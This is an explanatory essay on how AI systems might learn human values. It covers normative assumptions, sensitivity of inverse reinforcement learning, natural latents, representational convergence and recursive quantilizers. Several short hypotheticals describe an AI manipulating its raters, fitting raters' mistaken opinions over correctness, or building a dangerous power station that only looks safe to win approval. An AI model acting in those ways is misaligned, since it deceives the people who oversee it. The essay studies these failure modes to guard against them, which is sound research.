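Using other statements as evidence too brings in more information but also more lies. Engineers could train a system on a database of statements labelled true or false, but people supply the labels, which can also mislead. In *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017), Armstrong describes this as asking humans again, one level up.

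He also argues that people's judgments about bias depend on a view of what ought to matter. He compares three cases in which something other than the product raises a buyer's offer: the buyer hears an irrelevant number (anchoring), the seller compliments the buyer, or the compliment and the sale are broadcast to the world. Armstrong would call the first case a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second something in between. A commenter made a similar point about money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an inconsistent chooser steadily poorer and are usually taken as proof of irrationality. The commenter argued that someone who enjoyed making the trades would be paying for entertainment.

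Armstrong suggests training a system to recognise the main human emotions, and the stories people tell about themselves, before it interprets their answers. He concedes that this also depends on human labels. He expects it to fail less badly than letting the system draw its own categories, but offers no test of this.

### The dispute over Alice

People read one another's motives without any of this machinery, so perhaps a system could borrow the assumptions they use. Armstrong proposes this in a follow-up to his story about Alice, a poker player who calls either to win money or to please Bob by losing. Readers had objected that her other behaviour would soon reveal her motive. She might flirt with Bob, confide in a friend, or glimpse his cards and fold.

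Armstrong answers with the example of a non-human Alice, who wants Bob but behaves in every situation exactly as a money-seeking Alice would. People never consider such an Alice because they already assume that someone in love acts in certain ways, and they largely agree on those ways. He therefore thinks value learning is feasible in practice, even though it is impossible in theory. Researchers would extract these shared assumptions and build them into the learner.

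One critic asked why it should be easier to learn how people infer values than to learn the values themselves. Armstrong replied that the same assumptions would work for every person, and that they are part of what "human values" means. The critic granted that this might save work but saw no conceptual gain. An observer also has to infer how someone reads other people, and the impossibility theorem applies to that as it does to preferences. For example, a man who calls his neighbour greedy may be reporting what he believes, or he may be mistaken or envious.

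Armstrong accepted that extracting the assumptions is no easier than extracting the preferences, but he thought both could be done by looking inside the head, since two programs with identical outputs can compute them differently. People have mental models of their situation that include judgments of better and worse, and he would treat those judgments as the raw material of preferences. He acknowledged that this is itself a normative assumption. The critic doubted that neuroscience could find such models soon, and said someone would still have to decide which of them count. For example, a person imagining a friend's reaction also has a model that includes judgments, but they are the friend's judgments. Even so, the critic was more hopeful about this approach than about any other.

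The critic is right about the logic, but Armstrong's proposal has a practical advantage that they hardly discuss. Predicting what people will say about someone's motives is an ordinary prediction problem, and the predictions can be checked against what people actually say. A system that took those answers as correct would still reproduce any mistakes people share about one another.

### Unseen values follow from known ones

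Even a correct reading of everything Alice has done and said would leave gaps. De Font-Reaulx would fill them by following the links between means and ends, which give values what he calls a generative structure. His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over the outcomes x that o affects.

Here r(o) is what o is worth in itself. Impact(o, x) is the expected value of what happens with x if o occurs, minus the expected value if it doesn't, using the person's own beliefs about causes.

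His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might infer that she finds vaccinations rewarding. If a pill later protected her just as well, a system that had inferred this would still book the injection, while one that had inferred that she wanted to avoid flu could offer her the pill.

In the scorpion case, suppose a sting is worth −100 to Macron's cousin, who thinks a scorpion in the bedroom raises the chance of one from zero to 10%. The scorpion's impact is then −10. If the scorpion has no value in itself, its total value is also −10, and it would be negative for any chance of a sting above zero. This explains why de Font-Reaulx can be so confident about a stranger's preference.

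Suppose a scorpion breeder values having a scorpion nearby at 30. Their health matters to them just as much and their beliefs are the same, but the total is now +20. A learner could not infer the 30 from the value they place on health. De Font-Reaulx explicitly assumes that being vaccinated has no value in itself in Miriam's case, and the scorpion verdict needs the same assumption about having a scorpion nearby. A learner that uses the formula must therefore already know which outcomes people value for their own sake.

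The structure doesn't rule out the upside-down explanation either. If every r changes sign, so does every V, and a person who always picks the lowest total then behaves exactly like one who picked the highest total before the change. To rule this out, De Font-Reaulx relies on the usual assumption that people act effectively to get what they want.

His argument is strongest for catastrophes, which damage almost everything that people value. It is less helpful for judging, say, a drug that abolishes grief. Such a drug would bring relief but do some harm to love and memory, so judging it requires knowing how much the person values each, not just that all of them matter.

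### What a wrong assumption costs

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that this is not always the case. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means the rewards give the same ranking of all policies and 1 means they give opposite rankings. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart.

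Skalse and Abate show that if the learner has the wrong discount factor, however slight the error, the distance between the learned and true rewards is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. This holds for every model whose predictions stay the same when potentials shift reward between states, including the optimal and Boltzmann models, in any environment where actions make a difference.

A trip with two routes shows why. The direct route is worth 1. The detour has two legs, and the person's discount factor is 0.90.

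| Reward | First leg | Second leg | Detour at 0.90 | Detour at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −90 | 100 | 0 | 5 |

At 0.90 the detour is worth nothing under both rewards, so the person goes direct either way and their behaviour cannot show which reward is right. At 0.95 reward B favours the detour and reward A still doesn't. If the legs are worth −900 and 1,000, an error of only 0.01 has the same effect.

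Mistakes about how the world works are just as serious. Skalse and Abate use a grid with a slippery floor, where a step to the right lands straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward might give 1 point for each of these moves, while another might take away 1 point for the straight move and give 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point for stepping right. But if the learner wrongly assumes that the floor isn't slippery and every step goes straight, stepping right earns 1 point under the first reward and loses 1 point under the second.

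They also prove that small errors about behaviour itself can reverse the inferred reward. Someone who picks tea over coffee 50.1% of the time seems to prefer tea slightly, but at 49.9% they seem to prefer coffee. This error can matter because such near-even choices could come from someone with a very low β, who cares a great deal but chooses badly, as well as from someone who hardly cares.

All of these are worst cases, and some depend on large rewards that happen to cancel. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) had already found another in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. When actions are continuous, a model can be as close as you like to the person's true behaviour and still lead to a squared error in the reward's parameters that is more than half the largest possible. Their example changes the person's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the actions that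 happen to be in the data, and they think it unlikely in practice.

They also prove a more hopeful result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the model and the person.

The divergence is averaged over the situations the person actually meets, and halving it halves the bound. The proof requires that the data determine a single reward, and that the model and the person both satisfy strong log-concavity, with strength c. This condition roughly means that if an action becomes less appealing as a reward parameter rises, it must not become more appealing again as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple counterexample, a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

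The guarantee can also be very loose. For short-sighted people they bound the divergence by

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in the discount factor) / ((1 − assumed factor) × (1 − true factor)).

With five actions, rewards of at most 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500. In the grid experiments the unknown reward lies between 1 and 4, so the squared error cannot exceed 9 anyway.

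The experiments went better than the bound would suggest. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, who underestimated how often they would slip, or who were still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. The learner's estimate of the pad's location improved steadily as its model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation.

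In each of these experiments the learner had to find one number, such as the position of the pad, so it could not represent two large rewards that cancel. Skalse and Abate allow that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is still among them. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. A short list of features makes the learner less vulnerable to wrong assumptions about people, but more likely to omit something people care about.

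### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn how a person plans, so that nobody would have to list human biases in advance. They still had to assume that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This does not rule out the possibility that the person wants the opposite of what they pursue, so they also assumed either that the person plans close to optimally or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

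When the rewards for some tasks are known, the method trains a neural network to predict the person's behaviour from them. It then freezes the network and adjusts the rewards in the remaining tasks until the network's output matches what the person did there. When no rewards are known, training pushes the network towards optimal planning. The demonstrators were simulated agents in grid worlds, including one that gave in to nearby temptations and one that was overconfident about risky paths.

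Learning the planner sometimes led to more accurate inferred rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss far outweighed the gain, even when the researchers supplied some of the rewards. Exact planning with a slightly wrong model of rationality therefore did better. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need to combine learning with what is already known about human biases. Their networks date from 2019, and they expected the method to improve as such planners did. Even with better planners, the method would still need known rewards or near-optimal people, because someone has to say what the demonstrator wanted in the training tasks, or vouch that the demonstrator was good at them.

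## The case that the world and pretraining supply the concepts

Armstrong, de Font-Reaulx, and Shah and colleagues all rely on someone to choose an assumption about people in advance. Other researchers expect designers to have much less to choose, because any system that predicts the world well should learn most of the concepts people use to state their values. Feedback would then only have to show which of those concepts matter.

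If the world and pretraining supply the concepts, a system needs much less feedback. The no-free-lunch results show that a learner that treats every way of sorting situations as equally likely learns nothing about situations nobody has judged. A learner that starts with a million candidate concepts, one of which is right, can find it with about 20 well-chosen judgments, because each judgment can rule out half the remaining candidates. Children may learn words in a similar way. As Wentworth and Lorell point out in *Natural Latents* (2025), babies can pick up a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have largely worked out what it could refer to before they heard it.

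### Concepts that different minds would share

John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis in 2021. According to the hypothesis, most physical systems have a short summary that captures nearly everything about them that affects things far away. For example, a driver needs to know the position, size and speed of the lorry ahead, but not where its atoms are. People's everyday concepts are supposed to be summaries of this kind, and a wide range of minds, including artificial ones, should learn roughly the same summaries.

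Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about when two minds are bound to share a concept. It concerns latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses to explain what it observes without observing them directly, such as the bias of a coin. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each of them must use a variable that accounts for the whole connection between the observations, so that once they know its value, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. This condition is called mediation. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that either observation alone is enough to work it out:

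mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

If Alice's variable Λ is natural, then any variable Bob uses to explain the observations determines it. Both observations contain the value of Λ, and everything they have in common has to pass through Bob's variable, so his variable must contain Λ too. The converse also holds, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his explanation. Alice can therefore be sure that his variable determines hers only if each observation does so by itself.

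Goodman's emeralds are a small example. Suppose every stone is either green or blue all over, and Alice and Bob see one patch on its left side and one on its right. They don't know whether anyone examined the stone before time t. Colour is a natural latent here, since either patch reveals it and the patches have nothing else in common. "Grue" doesn't satisfy mediation, because a grue stone's colour depends on whether anyone examined it before t. Even if Bob knows the stone is grue, he can still learn the right patch's colour from the left one. To explain why the patches match, he also needs to know whether the stone was examined before t, and anyone who knows both that and whether the stone is grue knows whether it is green.

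This does not solve Goodman's riddle, which is about which predictions to make. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on their predictions and on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂. It explains why agents who generalise alike would share certain concepts, but not why they would generalise alike.

Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell extend the theorem to approximate ones. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Unless the coin is nearly fair, both batches give the same answer. On average, seeing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer from the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that any variable explaining the connection between the batches, such as the coin's bias, leaves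 at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's answer.

Temperature is a more familiar natural latent. Any small region of a gas at equilibrium gives almost the same reading, and regions far apart have little else in common. Some connections have no natural latent. The heights of two sisters are related, but nobody can work out what relates them from either height alone.

Nobody has shown which of these cases the concepts in human values resemble. An observer may need to know a remark's tone, the listener and the history between the two people all together to judge whether it was kind, which is the opposite of redundancy. Kindness as a trait may fit better, since someone who watched half of a person's dealings with others would probably reach the same verdict as someone who watched the other half. Wentworth and Lorell similarly compare the first 500 rolls of a biased die with the second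 500, because a single roll reveals so little about the bias.

They also give two informal reasons why minds might come to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between observations, so a system with limited capacity should tend to represent it. It is also the largest variable that every observation reveals, so a system that cannot depend on any single input should tend to track it.

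### What a text predictor has to know

Pretraining on text gives a more direct reason to expect models to learn human concepts. A language model learns to predict what people write, and people often describe one another's actions as cruel, fair or rude. To predict how a story continues after someone breaks a promise, a model has to anticipate who will be hurt and what they will say. Feedback would then only need to teach the model to answer honestly, because it would already have the concept of honesty.

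This argument works even if honesty is not a natural abstraction that an alien would discover, because people who have the concept wrote the training data. It also covers behaviour the system has never observed, since people write about imaginary and future cases. But a model might predict the word "honest" well without using the concept of honesty when it learns from ratings, and its concept might differ from people's in cases that are rare in text.

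### How far models agree with one another

If the world determines which concepts a good predictor learns, different models should come to represent things in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Fewer representations are adequate for a model that has to do many tasks, and a larger model is more likely to find the best one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

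They prove a version of this for an idealised world made up of separate events that a learner can either see in pictures or read about. The learner's task is to tell whether two observations occurred close together. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b becomes

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + a constant.

For example, if bread and butter each appear in 10% of scenes, chance alone would put them together in 1%. If they appear together in 4%, the logarithm of the ratio is log 4, or about 1.4. A learner that sees pictures and one that reads text will arrive at the same number if every event has exactly one picture and one description. Huh and colleagues computed how often colours occur together in images and in text, and both sources gave roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive.

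The condition fails for much real data. Huh and colleagues note that "I believe in the freedom of speech" is easy to write but hard to convey in a picture. Many statements about values are like this, so agreement between vision and language models is only indirect evidence about such statements. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also argues that Huh and colleagues' hypothesis is unclear, because the distribution of events in the world is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge to it.

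Huh and colleagues measured agreement between vision and language models using captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model. The score is the share of these neighbours that the two lists have in common. More capable language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks also agreed more with one another.

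Global measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compare the similarities between all pairs of items at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that two things inflate them. Wider models, which use longer lists of numbers, look more similar by chance. Deeper models do too, because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper models offer more matches to try. To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, and recomputed the best match many times. They then took a threshold that few of the shuffled scores exceeded and rescaled the real score:

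calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. An observed score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 thus becomes about 0.17. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

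You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changes two things at once, since it sets local neighbours against global distances. They joined all the items in each model by the shortest possible network without loops, and counted the links that two networks shared. After calibration, this global measure also tended to rise with capability. When they required the lengths of the shared links to match more closely, agreement fell and the upward trend flattened.

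Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured agreement on larger collections. In a collection of 1,024 images and captions, an item's ten nearest neighbours may include some that are barely related to it, because there is nothing closer. For one pairing of a vision model with a language model, the score was 0.135 on this collection and 0.008 on one of 15 million. Given a picture of a car and its caption, the vision model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model might find a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable, so they do share broad categories.

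Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with 55 language models. Agreement levelled off among recent models when capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, though the trend partly continued on measures closer to text prediction. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, whom they cite, had already reported limits in 2025, finding that alignment depends on how similar the two kinds of data are and how much information they share.

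Some of these criticisms may be too strong. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the collapse in large collections comes at least partly from using a fixed number of neighbours, which cover shorter distances as the collection grows. They also found that about 88% of the links shared by the shortest networks join an item to its nearest neighbour, so comparing these networks adds little to the local measure. Calibrating the best match over all layers can make the global trend disappear, but when they compared the models at a fixed depth, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question.

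Even when models have the same features, differences in their distances matter for preference learning. In the example of correct, long answers and wrong, short ones, changing the scale of length was enough to reverse which answer the learner preferred in a new pair. Pretraining may not fix these scales. Shi and colleagues study a simple autoencoder, a network that encodes its input and then reconstructs it. If the encoder doubles a feature, the final layer can halve it, leaving the output unchanged. Whether distances agree between runs therefore depends on details of the training procedure.

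Language models agree with one another far more than they agree with vision models. Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models rank captions within a category by similarity and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is encouraging for chatbots and reward models, most of which are built on language models. But language models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement may not come from the structure of the world. Base models also still differ in the values they pass on to reward models. None of these comparisons tests whether the models divide up moral situations as people do.

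### Whether human-like representations help

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 computer vision models to see whether those with more human-like representations learned better from a few examples. The relation was U-shaped, with the models most and least similar to people doing better than those in between. The most similar models also coped better with unusual images and with changes in the kind of data. A model can therefore recognise objects well even if it represents them very differently from people.

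It is less likely to work for predicting what people approve of, since people's own sense of which actions are alike helps determine their judgments. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, give the example of a robot that steals candy and gets a penalty. Its owner wants it to avoid similar harmful acts too, without having to commit each one first. Their theory treats the robot as a student that has a number for the similarity of every pair of actions. In the simplest case it has feedback y₁ and y₂ on two actions, and its prediction for a third action is

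prediction = s × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + t),

where s is the similarity of the new action to each of the old ones, and t is the similarity of the old ones to each other. Suppose stealing candy and taking a colleague's lunch both score −1, and t is 0.5. If the owner regards pocketing a waiter's tip as quite similar to both, with s at 0.6, the prediction should be −0.8. A robot that puts s at only 0.1 predicts −0.13, and so treats the new theft as almost harmless. Both have had the same feedback.

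To test this, Wynn and colleagues asked people to rate written descriptions of actions on ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. They also collected judgments from people and language models about how similar the actions were. Each agent received one fixed table of similarities and had to learn the ratings by trial and error. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten actions drawn at random from a set of 50 and received a noisy version of that action's human rating. Agents with more human-like tables earned higher ratings, chose fewer actions that people had rated below 50, and did better on actions they had not seen.

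The design isolates the effect of similarity well, because the agent got nothing else from the language model. The result supports the claim that human-like concepts help an agent learn more from the same feedback. But the differences between the tables also show that pretraining doesn't supply those concepts equally well in every model. Wynn and colleagues describe human-like representations as helpful but not sufficient for learning values.

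Even a system with accurate concepts can misread a person who lacks some of them. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues imagine a pedestrian who stands in a bicycle lane without knowing what it is. An observer who assumes everyone recognises the lane may conclude the pedestrian wants to be hit. In a second example, Alice prefers a bakery inside a courtyard but goes to a fast-food restaurant because she doesn't realise she could reach the bakery through an unlocked building.

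They turned the second example into three grid mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and shortcuts through some of the obstacles. One simulated walker preferred pink but didn't notice the shortcuts, so it could reach the pink goal in only one maze and went to yellow in the other two. A standard inverse reinforcement learner confidently inferred that the walker preferred yellow. A learner that also modelled whether the walker had noticed the shortcuts correctly inferred that it preferred pink. When the walker did understand the shortcuts, both learners did equally well.

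Rane and colleagues then showed the same routes to 100 people and asked whether the walker knew about the shortcuts and which goal the walker preferred. Their answers were much closer to those of the learner that considered both. But the mazes made the task easy in one respect, because the successful learner started with the information that walkers might overlook shortcuts and never had to discover which concept a person was missing.

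### Finding what a human concept refers to

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth himself sets out one of the main obstacles to relying on shared concepts. People care about things such as trees, other people and happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. He therefore describes human values as a function of latent variables in people's models of the world. A machine with a different model may have no matching variables. For instance, someone may want ghosts to be happy, not just to believe they are, but if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a helper should do.

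The problem remains even when the concept does refer to something. *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI that shows a person pictures from possible worlds and asks which world is better. Genocide is taking place in some of these worlds, but most of the pictures don't show it. The person ranks a world low only when the news in the picture shows mass graves, so the AI concludes that people prefer genocides to go unreported. Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead would help only if they could predict what those actions would do. Some actions may not make sense within their understanding of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have made sense to a premodern person.

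Using the person's model of the world would carry over their mistakes, but some of the things the person values may be undefined in the machine's own model. Wentworth answers that many concepts do correspond to something in the world. Even an alien with a very different model could notice that trees share a pattern and that examining one tree gives information about others. If both models have a natural latent for that pattern, the theorem guarantees that a translation exists. For a concept like ghosts, which corresponds to nothing real, a system could report that it has found no match instead of choosing the nearest one.

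Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that even when a translation is guaranteed to exist, agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. One reply is that if a system understands English as well as people do, someone can name a concept and the system can find the variable it refers to. This seems right for ordinary concepts such as trees, and the success of language models has made it more plausible. But identifying the variable doesn't make it the system's goal. A machine trained to get someone to press a button may accurately model what they mean by a safe power station and still design a dangerous one that looks safe until after they press it.

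Training on ratings can also lead a model to use the wrong concept from among those it already has. Suppose a language model represents both whether an answer is correct and whether a rater will think it is. If raters misjudge 5% of the answers, correctness matches 95% of the ratings, but the raters' opinion matches all of them. A learner that only tries to fit the ratings will favour the second concept. It may still settle on correctness if it has an inductive bias towards using that feature, but then having the concept was not enough on its own.

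Philosophers call a related difficulty the disjunction problem. If an internal state responds to both honest answers and sufficiently convincing dishonest ones, it might represent honesty and sometimes respond in error, or it might represent "honest or convincing". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the methods used to support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis cannot resolve this problem, because they only measure how representations vary together. Two models' representations could match perfectly while both represent "honest or convincing".

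### Why unlabelled data cannot separate the factors

Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that, without some inductive bias, a learner cannot recover the separate factors behind its data from unlabelled examples. Suppose two independent factors z₁ and z₂ generate a set of pictures, for example the width of a face and the brightness of the light, and both follow the same standard bell curve. Now define two mixtures:

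u = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

v = (z₁ − z₂) / √2.

The mixtures are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Anyone who knows u and v can calculate z₁ and z₂, so a model built on the mixtures can generate the same pictures with the same frequencies. No number of pictures will show which pair is the real one. The theorem covers any two or more independent factors with smooth distributions, and there are infinitely many ways to mix them.

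Mixing can change how a preference generalises. Let z₁ be an answer's correctness and z₂ its length, and suppose the learner looks for one feature that explains the ratings. If every correct answer in the data is long, a learner with separate features will choose either correctness or length. A learner with the mixed features will choose u, and will then score a short correct answer the same as a long wrong one. (The gradient learner in the earlier example would not notice this particular mixing, because it leaves all distances unchanged.)

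Like the no-free-lunch results, the theorem rules out learning without a bias but allows for a bias that nobody chose. The tendency towards simple solutions that Huh and colleagues describe might favour the separate factors. So might sparsity, the assumption that only a few concepts are active at a time. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes this assumption as more realistic than those that only restrict how representations may be rotated or scaled. A mixture of two rarely active concepts is active whenever either of them is, so a bias towards sparse features favours separating them. But Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found no reliable way to pick out the ones with well-separated factors without labels.

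Natural latents do not avoid the difficulty. If Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over the same observations, either latent determines the other, but the pairs (z₁, z₂) and (u, v) also determine each other. The guarantee is that the two latents carry the same information, which Alice and Bob may still divide into different features and measure on different scales.

There is a better reply based on human text, which contains something like labels. People have different words for correct and long, and they write about answers that are correct but rambling or brief but wrong. A model that learns to predict such sentences has good evidence that people treat the two properties as separate. But this evidence comes from human language, not from the structure of the world alone. It is also weaker for distinctions that people seldom put into words, and it doesn't determine how much weight each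 property will get from a few thousand ratings.

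## The case that the basis can itself be learned from people

A system can have the right concepts from pretraining and still give them the wrong weights. Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020) proposes that the system should learn these weights from people too, along with how to interpret what people tell it. His main example is how children learn language. Adults make mistakes when they speak, and nobody can state all the rules of English, but nearly every child still learns to tell correct usage from a slip of the tongue. Demski thinks "should" works the same way, because behaviour, ratings and rules all carry a lot of information about what people should do, but none of them defines it.

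### Feedback at every level

A designer who cannot write down what people value can have a system learn it, but must then write a loss function that measures how well the system has learned. A mistake in the loss function can be just as harmful as a mistake in stating the values directly. For example, if it rewards only agreement with the ratings, the system can do well by manipulating the raters. The system could learn the loss function too, but that requires another loss function one level up. Demski assumes that no loss function at any level is safe to optimise without limit, so he wants the system to keep learning at every level.

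Demski also assumes that any feedback may be wrong, so people should be able to offer it as evidence of a certain strength, which later evidence can outweigh. The system should also be able to reinterpret feedback. It might learn that someone's ratings are less reliable just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes "bad". Armstrong would supply these interpretations as normative assumptions, whereas Demski wants the system to learn them.

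People should also be able to criticise how a system reaches an answer, even when they can't fault the answer. Ruling out bad hypotheses one at a time achieves little. Suppose a system gives 20% probability to each of three similar hypotheses and 40% to everything else. If someone rules out the first because it involves manipulating people, a standard Bayesian update raises the other two to 25% each, although their resemblance to the first should count against them. A separate overseer could learn which kinds of hypothesis are bad, but nobody would correct the overseer. Demski therefore wants feedback to reach every part of the system that can change its behaviour, including the part that handles feedback.

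This gives infinitely many levels to learn, and people can comment on only a few, so what the system learns at one level has to carry over to the others.

### Recursive quantilization

Demski's first attempt at such a system uses quantilizers. A quantilizer optimises a value function without fully trusting it. It needs a value function, a "safe" distribution of options in which catastrophes are rare, and a fraction q. It ranks the options by value and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If a share c of the safe distribution is catastrophic, then

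chance of catastrophe ≤ c / q.

Suppose people have written 1,000 answers to a medical question. One is dangerously wrong, but it is so long and confidently worded that a reward model scores it highest. A system that picks the highest-scoring answer will return it every time. A quantilizer with q = 10% picks at random from the top 100 answers, so it returns the dangerous one on average once in 100 tries. With q = 1%, it picks from the top 10 and returns the dangerous answer once in 10 tries.

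In *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), Demski has the quantilizer choose among whole learners instead of answers. Each learner can answer ordinary questions, but it can also supply a value function for judging other learners and a safe distribution to draw them from. The procedure has four steps:

1. People supply the first safe distribution and the first value function, which takes their feedback literally.
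2. The quantilizer uses both to produce a new distribution of learners.
3. Two learners drawn independently from that distribution supply the next value function and the next safe distribution, and the quantilizer runs again.
4. The rounds continue until another one would leave the distribution unchanged. The user then puts questions to a learner drawn from it.

Because the draws are independent, no learner judges itself.

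A simplified case shows how this could change the basis for generalising. Suppose every correct answer in the ratings is long, but the raters also left comments saying that they cared about correctness. The first value function uses only the ratings, so learners that go by length tie with learners that go by correctness, and each kind makes up half of the first round's output. Suppose the correctness learners also use the comments, so any value function they supply ranks their own kind first, while the length learners ignore the comments and supply value functions that leave the two kinds tied. If each safe distribution repeats the previous mix, the next round produces a length learner only when a length learner supplies the value function and another is then picked at random. The share of length learners falls from 50% to 25%, then to 6% and 0.4%.

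If the length learners' value functions favoured their own kind instead, the share would stay at 50% no matter how many rounds followed. If the correctness learners were also indifferent, the length learners would take over. Demski describes the good case as a basin of attraction, a region where each round corrects the errors of the last. People have to give enough good feedback at the start for the system to start inside that region.

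Repetition also weakens the safety guarantee. If each round passes its risk on to the next safe distribution and multiplies it by ten, the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%, 10% and then 100%. Demski hopes that later rounds would recognise catastrophes better and so add less risk. If the first round added 1% and each later round added half as much as the one before, the total would stay below 2%. But he has no argument that the learners would improve that fast, and he now suspects that quantilizers are the wrong starting point.

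### Learning the prior

Paul Christiano, who worked on the idea at OpenAI, proposed a scheme that adds only one level, in which people judge the hypotheses a system uses as well as its predictions. He called this learning the prior, and *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains a simplified version. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano attributes bad generalisation to a mismatch between the kind of simplicity neural networks favour and what people find plausible.

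Normally, a network fits the training data and then extrapolates to new cases by itself. In Christiano's scheme, a search looks for a guide z, such as a set of notes about how the world works, that maximises

log(plausibility of z to people) + sum of log(probability that people using z give to each training outcome).

People then use the best guide to judge a sample of the new cases, and a network learns to imitate their judgments. The network only has to handle more cases like those in the sample, because people have already reasoned from the old cases to the new ones.

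For example, suppose that in 20 comparisons, raters chose a correct, long answer over a wrong, short one. People who use the guide "raters prefer longer answers" predict each choice with 99% confidence, while people who use "raters prefer correct answers" predict each with 95% confidence, because correctness is harder to judge than length. But when asked about the guides themselves, people find the second much more plausible.

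| Guide | Plausibility to people | Probability of all 20 choices | Product | Prediction for a short correct answer against a long wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer longer answers | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.08 | Long wrong answer wins |
| Raters prefer correct answers | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.32 | Short correct answer wins |

A learner that considered only fit would choose length. Including people's judgment of the guides makes correctness four times as likely and reverses the prediction for the new pair. With 54 or more such comparisons, though, the small advantage in fit would outweigh people's judgment, and the learner would choose length again. The method is most useful when the guides fit the data almost equally well, or when people are very sure that one of them is wrong.

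A guide that covered all of a large data set would be too long for anyone to read, so people would need AI assistants to help them judge it. *Imitative Generalisation* describes the idea as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Demski thinks that learning people's prior would solve most of the problem, but that people don't endorse all of their own reactions. In the discussion of *Learning Normativity*, a commenter suggested having people with assistants review one another's judgments. Demski replied that if this arrangement had systematic flaws in its reasoning, nobody could systematically correct them.

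### Where the regress stops

The main objection to Demski's plan is that carrying lessons from one level to another requires a measure of which situations are alike, and that measure is itself a basis for generalising. Suppose people comment on the first five levels and always say that manipulation is bad. As with Goodman's emeralds, their comments are equally consistent with manipulation being bad at every level and with it being bad up to the fifth level but good above it.

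Demski expects lessons to carry over between levels because each learner has to be compact and still answer questions at any level. Parts of a neural network would then be used at several levels, so a correction at the third level would also change the others. This makes some carry-over plausible, but which lessons spread depends on how the network shares its parts. Nobody chose how it does so, just as a reward model may represent length on a scale that nobody chose.

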